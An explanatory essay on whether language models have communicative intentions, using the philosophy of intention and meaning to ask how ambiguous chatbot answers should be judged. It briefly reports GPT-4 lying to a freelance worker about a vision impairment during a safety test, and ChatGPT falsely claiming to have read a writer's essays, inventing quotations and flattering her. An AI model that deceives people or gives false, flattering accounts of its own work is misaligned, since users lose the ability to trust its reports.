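# Whether language models have intentions, and how to judge their ambiguous answers

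## Intentions, meanings and ambiguous sentences

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice. Some of the sentences that chatbots produce can express more than one claim. When a person utters such a sentence, listeners usually settle what the person said by asking which claim he or she intended. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything. This matters in practice because a user, an examiner or a judge may have to decide whether a chatbot's ambiguous answer was correct, and the model may not have intended any claim.

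Suppose someone writes in a report that Frank punched a boy who was carrying a briefcase. A user asks a chatbot for a summary, and it outputs "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". This sentence has two readings, which are distinct claims that people can use it to express. The summary is true if "with the briefcase" identifies the boy, but false if it means that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon.

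Suppose a clerk had written the same summary. His employer could ask him what he meant. His claim was true if he had understood the report and merely worded the summary badly, but false if he had misread the report and believed that Frank swung the briefcase. It is unclear whether there is any fact about what the chatbot meant.

### Two accounts of intention

The word "intention" covers an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and the intentional action itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of a theory of intention is to explain what unites the three. Two accounts with opposite starting points are especially useful for thinking about language models.

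In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) counts an action as intentional when the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, understood as a request for a reason for acting. Someone who answers "He killed my father" gives such a reason. Someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question. Answering "For no particular reason" does not reject it, so idle doodling can still be intentional, although Anscombe added that there would be no intentional action if people never had any other answer to give. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social", and it does tie intention to a question that one person can ask another.

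A single action has many descriptions, and the agent may know only some of them. A man can know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank. In God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy apply the test to Anscombe's best-known case, a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, since he can say why he is doing it. He does not intentionally tap out a rhythm with the pump handle if he has not noticed the rhythm. Similarly, the clerk who phrased his summary badly can explain why he mentioned the briefcase when describing the boy. If his employer asks why he accused Frank of using it as a weapon, he will reply that he did not know he had made that accusation.

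On Anscombe's account, a person who acts for a reason knows that reason without having to observe himself. A chatbot will also produce a fluent reply to "Why did you write that?", but its explanation might be another plausible piece of text rather than an expression of such knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that some philosophers will resist the idea that people who act for a reason always have this self-knowledge.

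Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began with intentions about the future. "We are planning creatures," he wrote, and intentions are typically parts of plans. This makes them different from desires. Bratman could rationally desire both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he could not do both, but he could not rationally intend both. An intention settles what to do, sometimes between equally attractive options, and the agent then reasons from it. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train works out how to get to the station, turns down an invitation to breakfast, and does not keep reconsidering which train to take. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, applied the same idea to the design of a rational agent, where a major purpose of plans is to limit further reasoning.

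Bratman also denied that doing something intentionally requires an intention to do exactly that thing. He imagined playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If he skilfully hits the first target, he hits it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit the first, he must equally have intended to hit the second, and holding both intentions would be irrational. Trying to hit each target is not irrational, so Bratman concluded that he intended something, but not to hit the first target. Critics object that this adds states that resemble intentions but are not intentions, and some prefer to allow exceptions to the demand that intentions be consistent. If Bratman is right, a speaker could choose a word intentionally without having intended to use that particular word, so the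 lack of a detailed plan would not be enough to show that the words were unintentional.

Researchers can test one part of Bratman's account, commitment, by experiment. A commitment here is a choice already made that constrains later output, such as the secret object a player chooses before a guessing game. They can look for a commitment in a machine without first deciding whether the machine has beliefs or desires. Finding one would not establish an intention in Bratman's full sense, since an intention must also fit the agent's beliefs and guide the search for ways to carry it out.

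### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

Someone can intend to do something with words without intending to communicate it. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) tried to say what communication adds. He first set aside cases such as "Those spots mean measles", where the spots are evidence and cannot mean measles unless the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus, however, can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. This second kind of meaning, which leaves room for error, is the kind that matters for judging an answer.

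Grice argued that to mean something, a person must intend an audience to believe it, and to believe it partly because they recognise that intention. Intending the belief is not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe something, but he tells the detective nothing. Nor is it enough for the audience to recognise the intention, because they might have formed the belief anyway. Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with another man to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took the person who drew it to be informing him of something, and not just doodling.

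Grice drew from such cases the idea of what philosophers now call a communicative intention, which is an intention to get an audience to think or do something by having them recognise that very intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to have that recognition as part of his reason for believing it.

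Grice did not require a conscious plan behind each remark, and he denied wanting to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". A chatbot's lack of deliberate inner rehearsal would therefore not by itself show that it means nothing by its words. Grice also noticed that machines fit his account awkwardly. A red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by a particular change of the light. He still thought that the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions, but he did not say exactly whose or how.

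Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to convey by an utterance. Sentence meaning is what the words express by the conventions of the language. The two can differ when someone makes a slip of the tongue. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a speaker who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The speaker meant something true, but the sentence is false. In a trivia contest, the speaker would lose the point even if everyone recognized the slip.

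Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of meaning are related. In 1957 Grice tentatively suggested that sentence meaning derives from what speakers intend on particular occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating this as his settled view, since his later explanation of sentence meaning used semantic notions that do not reduce to speakers' intentions.

### Ambiguity, context-sensitivity and vagueness

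An ambiguous answer has at least two readings, which are true under different conditions. Ambiguity can have different sources, and the source affects how an intention could help resolve it.

Lexical ambiguity comes from a word form with more than one meaning. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", an example from Stone and Stojnić, the racket may be a noise or a piece of sports equipment. Structural ambiguity comes from the grammar. In "old men and women", the word "old" may apply to only the men or to both the men and the women. The briefcase summary is also structurally ambiguous, because "with the briefcase" may attach to "the boy" and describe him, or to "hit" and describe how Frank hit him.

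A context-sensitive expression is a word that contributes something different to a claim depending on when it is used. "She is happy" may be about a cat in one conversation and a friend in another, although "she" has the same dictionary meaning in both. Something besides that meaning must determine whom "she" refers to, and many philosophers have held that it is the speaker's intention.

Asking what the speaker intended may not make a vague claim any clearer. Take "Frank is bald". Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but there are uncertain cases in between, and baldness doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs. A speaker who calls Frank bald normally has no exact number in mind either. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the speaker's intention would ordinarily settle whether "racket" meant a noise, whether "old" covered the women, or whom "she" referred to.

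### How a chatbot produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-4, for example, processes "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles, websites and computer code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers adapt the model to work as an assistant. In one common method, people rate outputs, a separate reward model learns which outputs they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce outputs that score highly. When a user sends a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to those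 probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, one prompt can yield different answers. The request for a summary of the report might yield "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" in one run and "Frank hit a boy who was carrying a briefcase" in the next. Some models also write out reasoning before the answer, and that text influences the answer.

The procedure has no separate step in which anyone selects a reading. This distinguishes a chatbot from an automatic sign at a railway station, whose designers decided in advance which information each message would express. The model may still treat the readings differently. Millière and Buckner explain that older systems represented "bank" the same way whether the text was about a river or money. Current models use a mechanism called self-attention, which lets the rest of the passage affect how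 the model processes each word. A model that has processed the report about Frank might therefore represent the briefcase as something the boy was carrying. The description of the procedure does not show whether it does so, or whether such a representation would amount to an intention.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić state the philosophical problem as a conflict between three claims:

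1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Chatbot text is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. There are reasons to accept each one. People who complain that a chatbot stated a falsehood or invented a quotation assume that its text was meaningful, since a meaningless string cannot be false. The view that meaning requires communicative intentions comes from a long tradition in the philosophy of language. Philosophers in this tradition appeal to the speaker's intentions to explain which word a speaker is using when they say "racket", whom a pronoun refers to, and what the speaker takes for granted.

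The case against communicative intentions in chatbots rests on how developers build them. Stone and Stojnić point out that a reward model scores particular texts in particular dialogues. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one claim over texts that convey another, and it might favour certain words instead. In the briefcase example, training that rewards brevity could favour the ambiguous summary over the longer, clearer one, whichever reading was true. They add that choosing outputs for a high score need not involve commitment in Bratman's sense, and that raters' general preferences are quite different from an intention that a particular reader should recognise.

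These arguments are strong reasons not to attribute intentions hastily, but they are not conclusive. Training for a high score might still produce a system that settles on a claim early and then chooses words to express it. This possibility matters more when a model writes out its reasoning, because it could write that the boy was carrying the briefcase, and that sentence could then influence its summary. Stone and Stojnić reply that such steps may make the output more coherent while the same reward model still guides the choice. But much of what Bratman required of an intention is that it constrain later choices, so their reply does not rule out something close to an intention.

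Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot text is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić hold that text can be meaningful without communicative intentions, and Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots have such intentions.

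## A bat in the window and the case that chatbot text has no meaning

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers and literary theorists imagined text that nobody meant. The literary theorist P. D. Juhl discussed words that a monkey types by accident or that erosion leaves on a rock. Bo Pettersson thinks this prompted the example in *Against Theory* (Knapp and Michaels 1982), in which a walker finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" in the sand. A wave washes over the beach and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker may suspect that somebody arranged this. Knapp and Michaels argued that if she decides it was an accident, she should also conclude that the marks only look like words.

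The philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Brains in a vat* (1981) with an ant crawling over sand, leaving a trail that by pure chance looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. But chatbots are not fluent by chance. Developers train the model on human writing so that it will produce similar sentences, and the ant had no such training.

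Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but as the blogger anotherpanacea writes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, "when a bear attacks, the octopus is useless". Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, and concluded that a system cannot learn it from the form of language alone.

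In 2024, Millière and Buckner asked a narrower question, which was whether there is a fact about what a model meant by an ambiguous sentence. For example, a model might end a paragraph about a chief executive's retirement with "She left the company in a strong position," and nothing earlier in the paragraph might settle whether the company or the executive was in a strong position. They doubted that there is a fact about which one the model meant, because communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit with a person's other beliefs and aims. The same model will give accurate information about birds when asked to respond as a bird scientist, and may claim that birds are robots when asked to respond as a conspiracy theorist.

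Millière and Buckner allowed that models might have something analogous to communicative intentions. In a safety test of GPT-4, the model needed a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Millière and Buckner called this an anecdote, but it suggests that a goal in the prompt can lead to a sub-goal of getting someone to believe something.

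### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing a chatbot outputs means anything, which goes further than doubting whether an ambiguous sentence has one determinate meaning. In their view, words have literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and language models cannot have those intentions. Their argument begins with a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Their next example is "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", the same sentence as the chatbot's summary.

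In the simplest case, Sita believes that the animal is stuck in the window and says so. Her words are about the animal, and the obvious explanation is that she intended them to be.

Now suppose that Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal. Everyone else present can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though every listener reasonably understood her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite no survey, and someone might call her statement false simply because her belief about what is in the window is false. But the judgment is plausible, and it fits the case of the clerk who misread the report, whose claim would be false even if every reader happened to take it the right way.

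In another version, Sita can see that the thing in the window is one kind of bat or the other, but not which. It would be very strange for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a sincere speaker must have one of the two concepts in mind. This conclusion is less well supported than the one about the mistaken Sita. The strangeness shows that she shouldn't say the sentence, because it would mislead her listeners, but not that it would be meaningless if she did.

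Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception, in which another person's intention fixes what a speaker's ambiguous word means. Sita might overhear "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which sense of "bat" the speaker had in mind, and later report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The original speaker's intention then fixes what "bat" means in her report, even if she doesn't know which sense that is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people seldom use ambiguous words this way. Chatbots may do so more often, since users regularly ask them to repeat or summarize what other people wrote, but in their view borrowing a meaning requires an intention to defer.

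### Pronouns, heights and boots

Pronouns raise the same problem as the word "bat". In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", "he" most naturally refers to David, but the speaker could be pointing at another man. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a chatbot's inability to point doesn't guarantee that its "he" refers to David, because a speaker needn't point if the other man is already prominent enough in the situation. Limiting pronouns to people the text has mentioned would still leave some sentences ambiguous. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", Maya is probably wearing her own glasses. But if Sita can only see distant things with her red glasses on, the sentence could easily be about Sita. With a different background story, Maya could be wearing Sita's glasses.

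"Malik is quite tall" leaves its meaning open in a different way. Malik is a five-year-old boy, 130 centimetres tall, whom Sita babysits. He is tall for his age but short for a human being. If Sita says this and it is true, she must be comparing him with children like him, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention generally settles the comparison. When a model outputs the sentence, they say, nothing settles it unless the model is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". That exception matters for chatbots, which nearly always respond to a prompt. A user who asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old has already supplied the comparison. If the user's question can settle the comparison, the model does not always need an intention of its own to do so.

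Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think a speaker can mean anything she likes. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car's storage space in British English. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita cannot use it to make a claim about a car, because she has every reason to expect them to misunderstand her. Her listeners also misunderstood her in the window case, but there she could still mean what she intended. She did not know that the thing in the window was a cricket bat, so she had no reason to expect them to think she was talking about one.

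### From ambiguous sentences to all sentences

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that most chatbot sentences have a meaning. If intentions are needed only to choose between readings, a sentence with one reading can have a meaning without them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that every string of letters has many possible interpretations, because a different language could have given the same marks any meaning. The marks mean what they do in English because of conventions, which are arbitrary and change over time, as the meaning of "awful" has. So something must connect this use of the marks with the conventions of English rather than those of another possible language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the speaker's attitudes make this connection. To express a claim with an expression in a language, a speaker needs beliefs about what the expression means in that language, a desire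 or intention to express the claim, and beliefs about how other people, or she herself in future, will interpret it.

The speaker's attitudes do not seem to be the only thing that could make the connection. When a user writes to a chatbot in English and it replies in English, the setting already gives a reason to apply English conventions. Stone and Stojnić hold that those conventions are enough for meaning, whatever the producer of the words has in mind. But even if they are right that the summary about Frank is a meaningful English sentence, English allows two readings of it. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about ambiguous sentences could still succeed if their argument about all sentences fails.

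### Intentions that nobody puts into words

People don't consciously decide to follow the conventions of English before they speak, and a child can talk without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore say that the attitudes they require are usually implicit. An explicit attitude is a thought made up of concepts, and a person can put it into words. An implicit attitude carries information in another form and shows in behaviour.

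On their account, someone has implicit beliefs about a subject when parts of an internal system correspond to things in that subject, and the properties of those parts vary systematically with the properties of the things. Sita implicitly knows what the two words spelled "bat" mean because she has a concept corresponding to each. They treat an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a thought containing the animal concept leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to communicate something about the animal.

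To qualify, then, a machine needs internal states that distinguish the two kinds of bat and explain which words it produces. It doesn't have to deliberate or be able to report its intentions, so qualifying is easier than it might seem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack the required states.

One argument is that tokenisation discards information. In a common method, byte pair encoding, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often. With English training text, it is likely to create a token for "ee" but not for "aa". Because the program merges by frequency rather than meaning, the tokens often fail to match words or meaningful parts of words. This is an accurate description of the input, but people recover words from letters, which don't match units of meaning either. To show that a model cannot do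 something similar, one would have to examine what happens after tokenisation.

Another reason is that developers train models to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any implicit beliefs models might have are therefore about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intentions are to predict the next one. They add that the same kind of network can process images, brain scans or proteins once somebody has turned these into tokens. In their view, the network has no way of knowing whether its vectors (the lists of numbers it computes with) encode language or "the brain activity of a fish".

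Millière and Buckner call one version of this reasoning the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Likewise, calling a model a next-token predictor does not show that it lacks beliefs about bats, unless there is also evidence that a next-token predictor could not have them. The description is also incomplete for chatbots, because training with a reward model reinforces whole answers, which need not match any text in a dataset. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pre-training, with human feedback perhaps helping to define the correct completion.

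They also compare how Sita and a model answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. Sita connects the names with the places, recalls that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the station is near the university, and chooses words to express these beliefs. A model, they say, has no memories of either place, only information about which sequences of tokens are likely to occur together, and it draws the next token at random. Sita may also choose among many wordings, but all of them express the same claim. The tokens a model draws from do not all lead to the same claim, and one early draw can produce an answer that contradicts the model's answer on another occasion.

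The random draw counts against an intention that persists from one run to the next, but it is weaker evidence about what happens within a run. The ambiguous summary and the clearer one might come from different runs in which the same representation of the report made both sentences likely. The wording would then be due to chance, as it might be for a person who would have been equally happy with either sentence. If the model instead outputs in half of the runs that Frank swung the briefcase, there is much less reason to think that it had settled on anything before the draw.

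### One vector or many

The objection most relevant to ambiguity comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who write that a model will encode the letters of "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to the mammal or to the equipment. Even if a state involving that vector caused the output, it could not determine which of the two the output was about.

This is true of the input to a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Each token starts with a stored vector, which is the same in every text apart from information about the token's position. The network then passes the vectors through layers, where self-attention adjusts them to the context. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026), a study of how English speakers pronounce words that sound alike, uses these contextual vectors to represent what a word means on a particular occasion. The researchers got them by giving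 GPT-2, a small early language model, five-word stretches of text that ended in the word they were studying.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of three models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. They used pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief", and measured the distance between the two vectors for the shared word. Their measure was cosine distance, which for vectors *a* and *b* is

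1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The distance between two vectors is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the medium-sized model, the median distance was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle layers and 0.48 in the late layers. In Qwen, the corresponding medians were 0.38, 0.63 and 0.42. So a model doesn't have just one vector for each word.

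The vectors might differ for reasons other than sense. These models process each word using only the words before it. In another of the pairs, "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", "bank" comes before "river" and "money", so those words cannot explain why its vectors differ. To check whether position or grammatical role could explain their results, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances in Llama were much smaller, at 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers. This is some evidence that sense matters, although a stricter test would compare the same sense of a word in unrelated sentences. Scott and colleagues also cite Proietti and colleagues (2024), who found that other language models' representations of similar senses cluster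 together.

They then tested whether the vectors affect a model's output. They took the vector for a word in one sentence, inserted it at the same position in the other, and ran the remaining layers. Then they counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23 to 34 per cent when they swapped vectors in early layers, 66 to 79 in middle layers, and 95 to 97 in late layers. The late result is nearly automatic, because the model computes its predictions from the final layer's vector. The middle result is more informative, because the inserted vector largely determined the prediction even though several layers still had access to the words of the other sentence.

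Models also do fairly well at identifying word senses when asked. According to *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on word senses in historical languages, Meconi and colleagues found in 2025 that top systems such as GPT-4o approached the accuracy of specialised programs but still trailed expert human annotators. They did worse on rare and subtle senses. These results and the findings about vectors make it very likely that models often distinguish the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that the encoding "cannot resolve ambiguity" is therefore true only of the stored vectors, not of the whole network.

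None of these experiments tested a sentence like the summary about Frank. "Briefcase" has the same sense in both readings, but the readings differ in whether the phrase describes the boy or the blow. A model would need to represent how the briefcase was involved in the incident. Contextual vectors could carry this information, but evidence about "bank" and "bear" does not show that they do.

### Whether a word sense amounts to an intention

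A model that has different states for the two meanings of "bat" meets part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of an implicit intention. It would meet the rest if one of those states both represented the animal and explained why the model produced the word. The experiments do not show that a state does either.

Scott and colleagues supplied the words they studied. When a model writes "bat" itself, it computes the probability of that word from the vectors for the text before it, and "bat" gets its own vector only afterwards. That vector could therefore carry the animal sense and affect the rest of the sentence without explaining why the model chose "bat". To find a state that does explain the choice, researchers would have to look at what the model computed before it produced the word. Such a state could well exist if the preceding text had already fixed the topic. It still might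 not be a commitment in Bratman's sense, since it could change or disappear as soon as the next sentence begins.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not discuss contextual vectors, but they write that any set of vectors "could be interpreted in a multitude of different ways". They would hold this even of a model whose tokens matched words perfectly. This suggests they would answer that two distinct vectors for "bat" show that the model separates two patterns of word use, but not that one pattern is about mammals and the other about sports equipment.

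Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply similar reasoning to a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), who hold that a representation can get its meaning from its relations to other representations. The clearest example is "and". Someone who can infer "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and can infer each of those claims from "A and B", seems to have the concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure. Its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the 1s may stand for high voltage, a bright light or a state of anything else that has two states. They argue that the structure amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B already express claims, and they deny that anything in a language model does.

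They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If text in English* had the same statistical properties as text in English, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and produce the same outputs. They use this thought experiment to challenge the view that chatbot text inherits meaning from human text much as a photocopy does, but it also applies to contextual vectors. If the vectors would be the same whether people were writing about bats or something else, they can't by themselves determine what they are about.

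The thought experiment is weaker than it looks. A community probably couldn't use its words for completely different things and still write the same sentences in the same proportions, since what people write depends heavily on what they are writing about. Even if such a community existed, it would show at most that a model's weights do not determine meaning by themselves. Many philosophers think the same is true of the human brain, because what a person's word refers to depends partly on the surroundings and community in which she learned it.

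Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that their point about ambiguity is different from Bender and Koller's complaint that models have no contact with the things words refer to. They would be right if models had only one vector for "bat", because a model could then be in regular contact with both kinds of bat and still have no state that settled which kind its sentence was about. But once a model has different states for different senses, the objection is that nothing connects those states with actual bats, which is a complaint about reference much like Bender and Koller's. The sentences about Sita do not show that a language model cannot have states that refer.

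### Ersatz meaning and false answers

Chatbot text seems meaningful, and people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with their own version of the ant story, in which the trail happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita may know how the trail came about and still find herself taking it to be about an animal, or about a cricket bat, depending on which concept comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader assigns in this way ersatz meaning, and they think it is the only meaning chatbot text has. Ersatz meaning can still be useful. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* includes a figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say came from ChatGPT.

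Some pretences about what a chatbot means are more useful than others. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is strictly no fact about what "bat" means here. A reader who took it to mean a piece of sports equipment would not be misunderstanding the answer, because it has no intended meaning. But her reading would not be useful, because it would make the sentence irrelevant to the question and obviously false, and she would learn nothing from it.

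Hattiangadi and Schoubye base this on the rule that, other things being equal, readers should choose the interpretation that offers them the greatest expected epistemic utility, meaning benefits such as true beliefs and new knowledge. Josh Dever and Herman Cappelen use the same rule to argue that AI outputs really have meaning, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye use it only to choose among pretences.

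They give no formula, but a simple version is easy to write down. If a reading has probability *p* of being true, a true belief would be worth *g* to the reader and a false one would cost her *c*, then its expected benefit is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose a user who has not seen the report about Frank thinks it 80 per cent likely that he hit a boy who was carrying a briefcase, and 30 per cent likely that he used a briefcase as a weapon. Both could be true, so the figures need not add up to 100. If a true belief counts as 1 and a false one as −1, the first reading scores 0.6 and the second −0.4, so she should take the briefcase to be the boy's. But an investigator who mainly wants to know about weapons might count a true belief on that subject as 5 and a false one still as −1. The weapon reading then scores 0.8, higher than the other, although the investigator thinks it is probably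 false. The same summary would then have one ersatz meaning for the user and another for the investigator. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could avoid this by valuing all true beliefs equally, but then the rule would not reflect what the reader is trying to find out.

The rule also helps little when someone already knows the facts. An employer who has read the report cannot learn anything about the incident from either reading of the summary, so the expected benefit gives no reason to prefer one. Yet this employer is the person who can judge whether the summary is accurate. And if the employer chose whichever reading was true, no ambiguous answer with a true reading could count as a mistake.

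If a chatbot's answer has no meaning, it is not strictly false, any more than the ant's trail is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still need a way to describe chatbots' errors, and they define hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". This standard works for an answer with one obvious reading. It requires only that competent readers would largely agree about how to take the words, whether or not the model meant anything by them. It differs from the rule about expected benefit, because the most natural reading of a sentence may not be the one that would teach a particular reader the most.

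"Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" has two readings, and neither is clearly the natural one when the sentence stands alone. Both entail that Frank hit a boy, so the summary would be false on any ordinary reading if he had hit nobody. In fact, he hit a boy who was carrying the briefcase. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the summary is therefore neither right nor wrong about how the briefcase was involved, and a user who concludes that Frank swung it has formed a false belief without misunderstanding the chatbot. The employer could still criticise the summary for leading the user to that belief. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument doesn't rule out that the model represented the briefcase as the boy's and that this representation led to the sentence. If it did, there would be a reason to call the summary true but badly worded.

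## A chatbot's false praise and the case that words keep their ordinary meaning

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, the writer Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT. She had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to send a literary agent as links. Stone and Stojnić use the conversation to argue that chatbot text has its ordinary meaning, whether or not chatbots intend anything.

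She asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were strongest. It output that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to the first essay, and the reply called it "a stunning piece". Later she grew suspicious because a reply about another essay had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her work. It output "I am actually reading them" and praised a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. In a later apology, it output that it had never seen the references to Madonna and Instagram because the publishing site Substack restricts access. It added that it could usually read essays on another site, Medium. Stone and Stojnić say that it had not read the Medium essays either.

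In *LLMs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the replies as "lie after lie". He then qualified this by saying that language models don't really lie, because they don't really have intentions, although much of what they make up is untrue. Marcus expected models that could open links to do better in this sort of conversation. But his qualification raises the question of how any chatbot's text can be untrue if the chatbot did not intend to convey anything.

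### Calling an answer false

Stone and Stojnić point out that people who criticize these replies in ordinary terms assign them a meaning. "I am actually reading them" is false only if it makes a claim about reading and "them" refers to the essays. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when its output matches a user's hopes or opinions even when this makes it less accurate, and nobody can judge that match without knowing what the output means. They also call invented quotations hallucinations, which implies that a better answer could have quoted the real essay.

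This shows how people talk about chatbots, but they could be mistaken. Emily Bender and her colleagues, who compared language models to parrots in 2021, held that readers project meaning onto the models' text. Someone who agrees with them can still complain that ChatGPT produced sentences that misled Guinzburg about what it had read. Stone and Stojnić accept that critics could rephrase all their complaints this way, but object that the rephrasing is cumbersome and that the same reasoning would leave human speech with no meaning except what listeners read into it. The first objection is weak, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye can simply call the replies false on their most natural interpretation. The second is more serious, and Stone and Stojnić support it with a story about a doctor.

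Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at six. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, so it is five. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor had a different patient and time in mind. If words had meaning only when they matched what the speaker had in mind, the instruction would have meant nothing. Stone and Stojnić think neither the doctor nor the nurse would accept that.

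In a second version, Dr. X accidentally texts the nurse a message he wrote for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a test on a patient. Again, Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse only imagined that the message meant something.

Someone who thinks that intentions determine meaning has a good reply to the first story. Dr. X intended to refer to Mary, but he also intended to refer to the patient in the room he was pointing at, and to a time two hours after he spoke. Those other intentions fit what the nurse did, so the story shows only that some of a speaker's intentions do not affect what his words mean. The text message is harder to explain this way, since Dr. X had no patient in mind when he wrote it. But it is also less clear that the message was an instruction to test a patient. The nurse may instead have reasonably misread a message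 about a child's test.

### Which word a speaker has produced

Stone and Stojnić reject one of the three incompatible claims about chatbots, that meaning requires communicative intentions. They therefore don't need to credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and intentions, as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do. They complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a chatbot.

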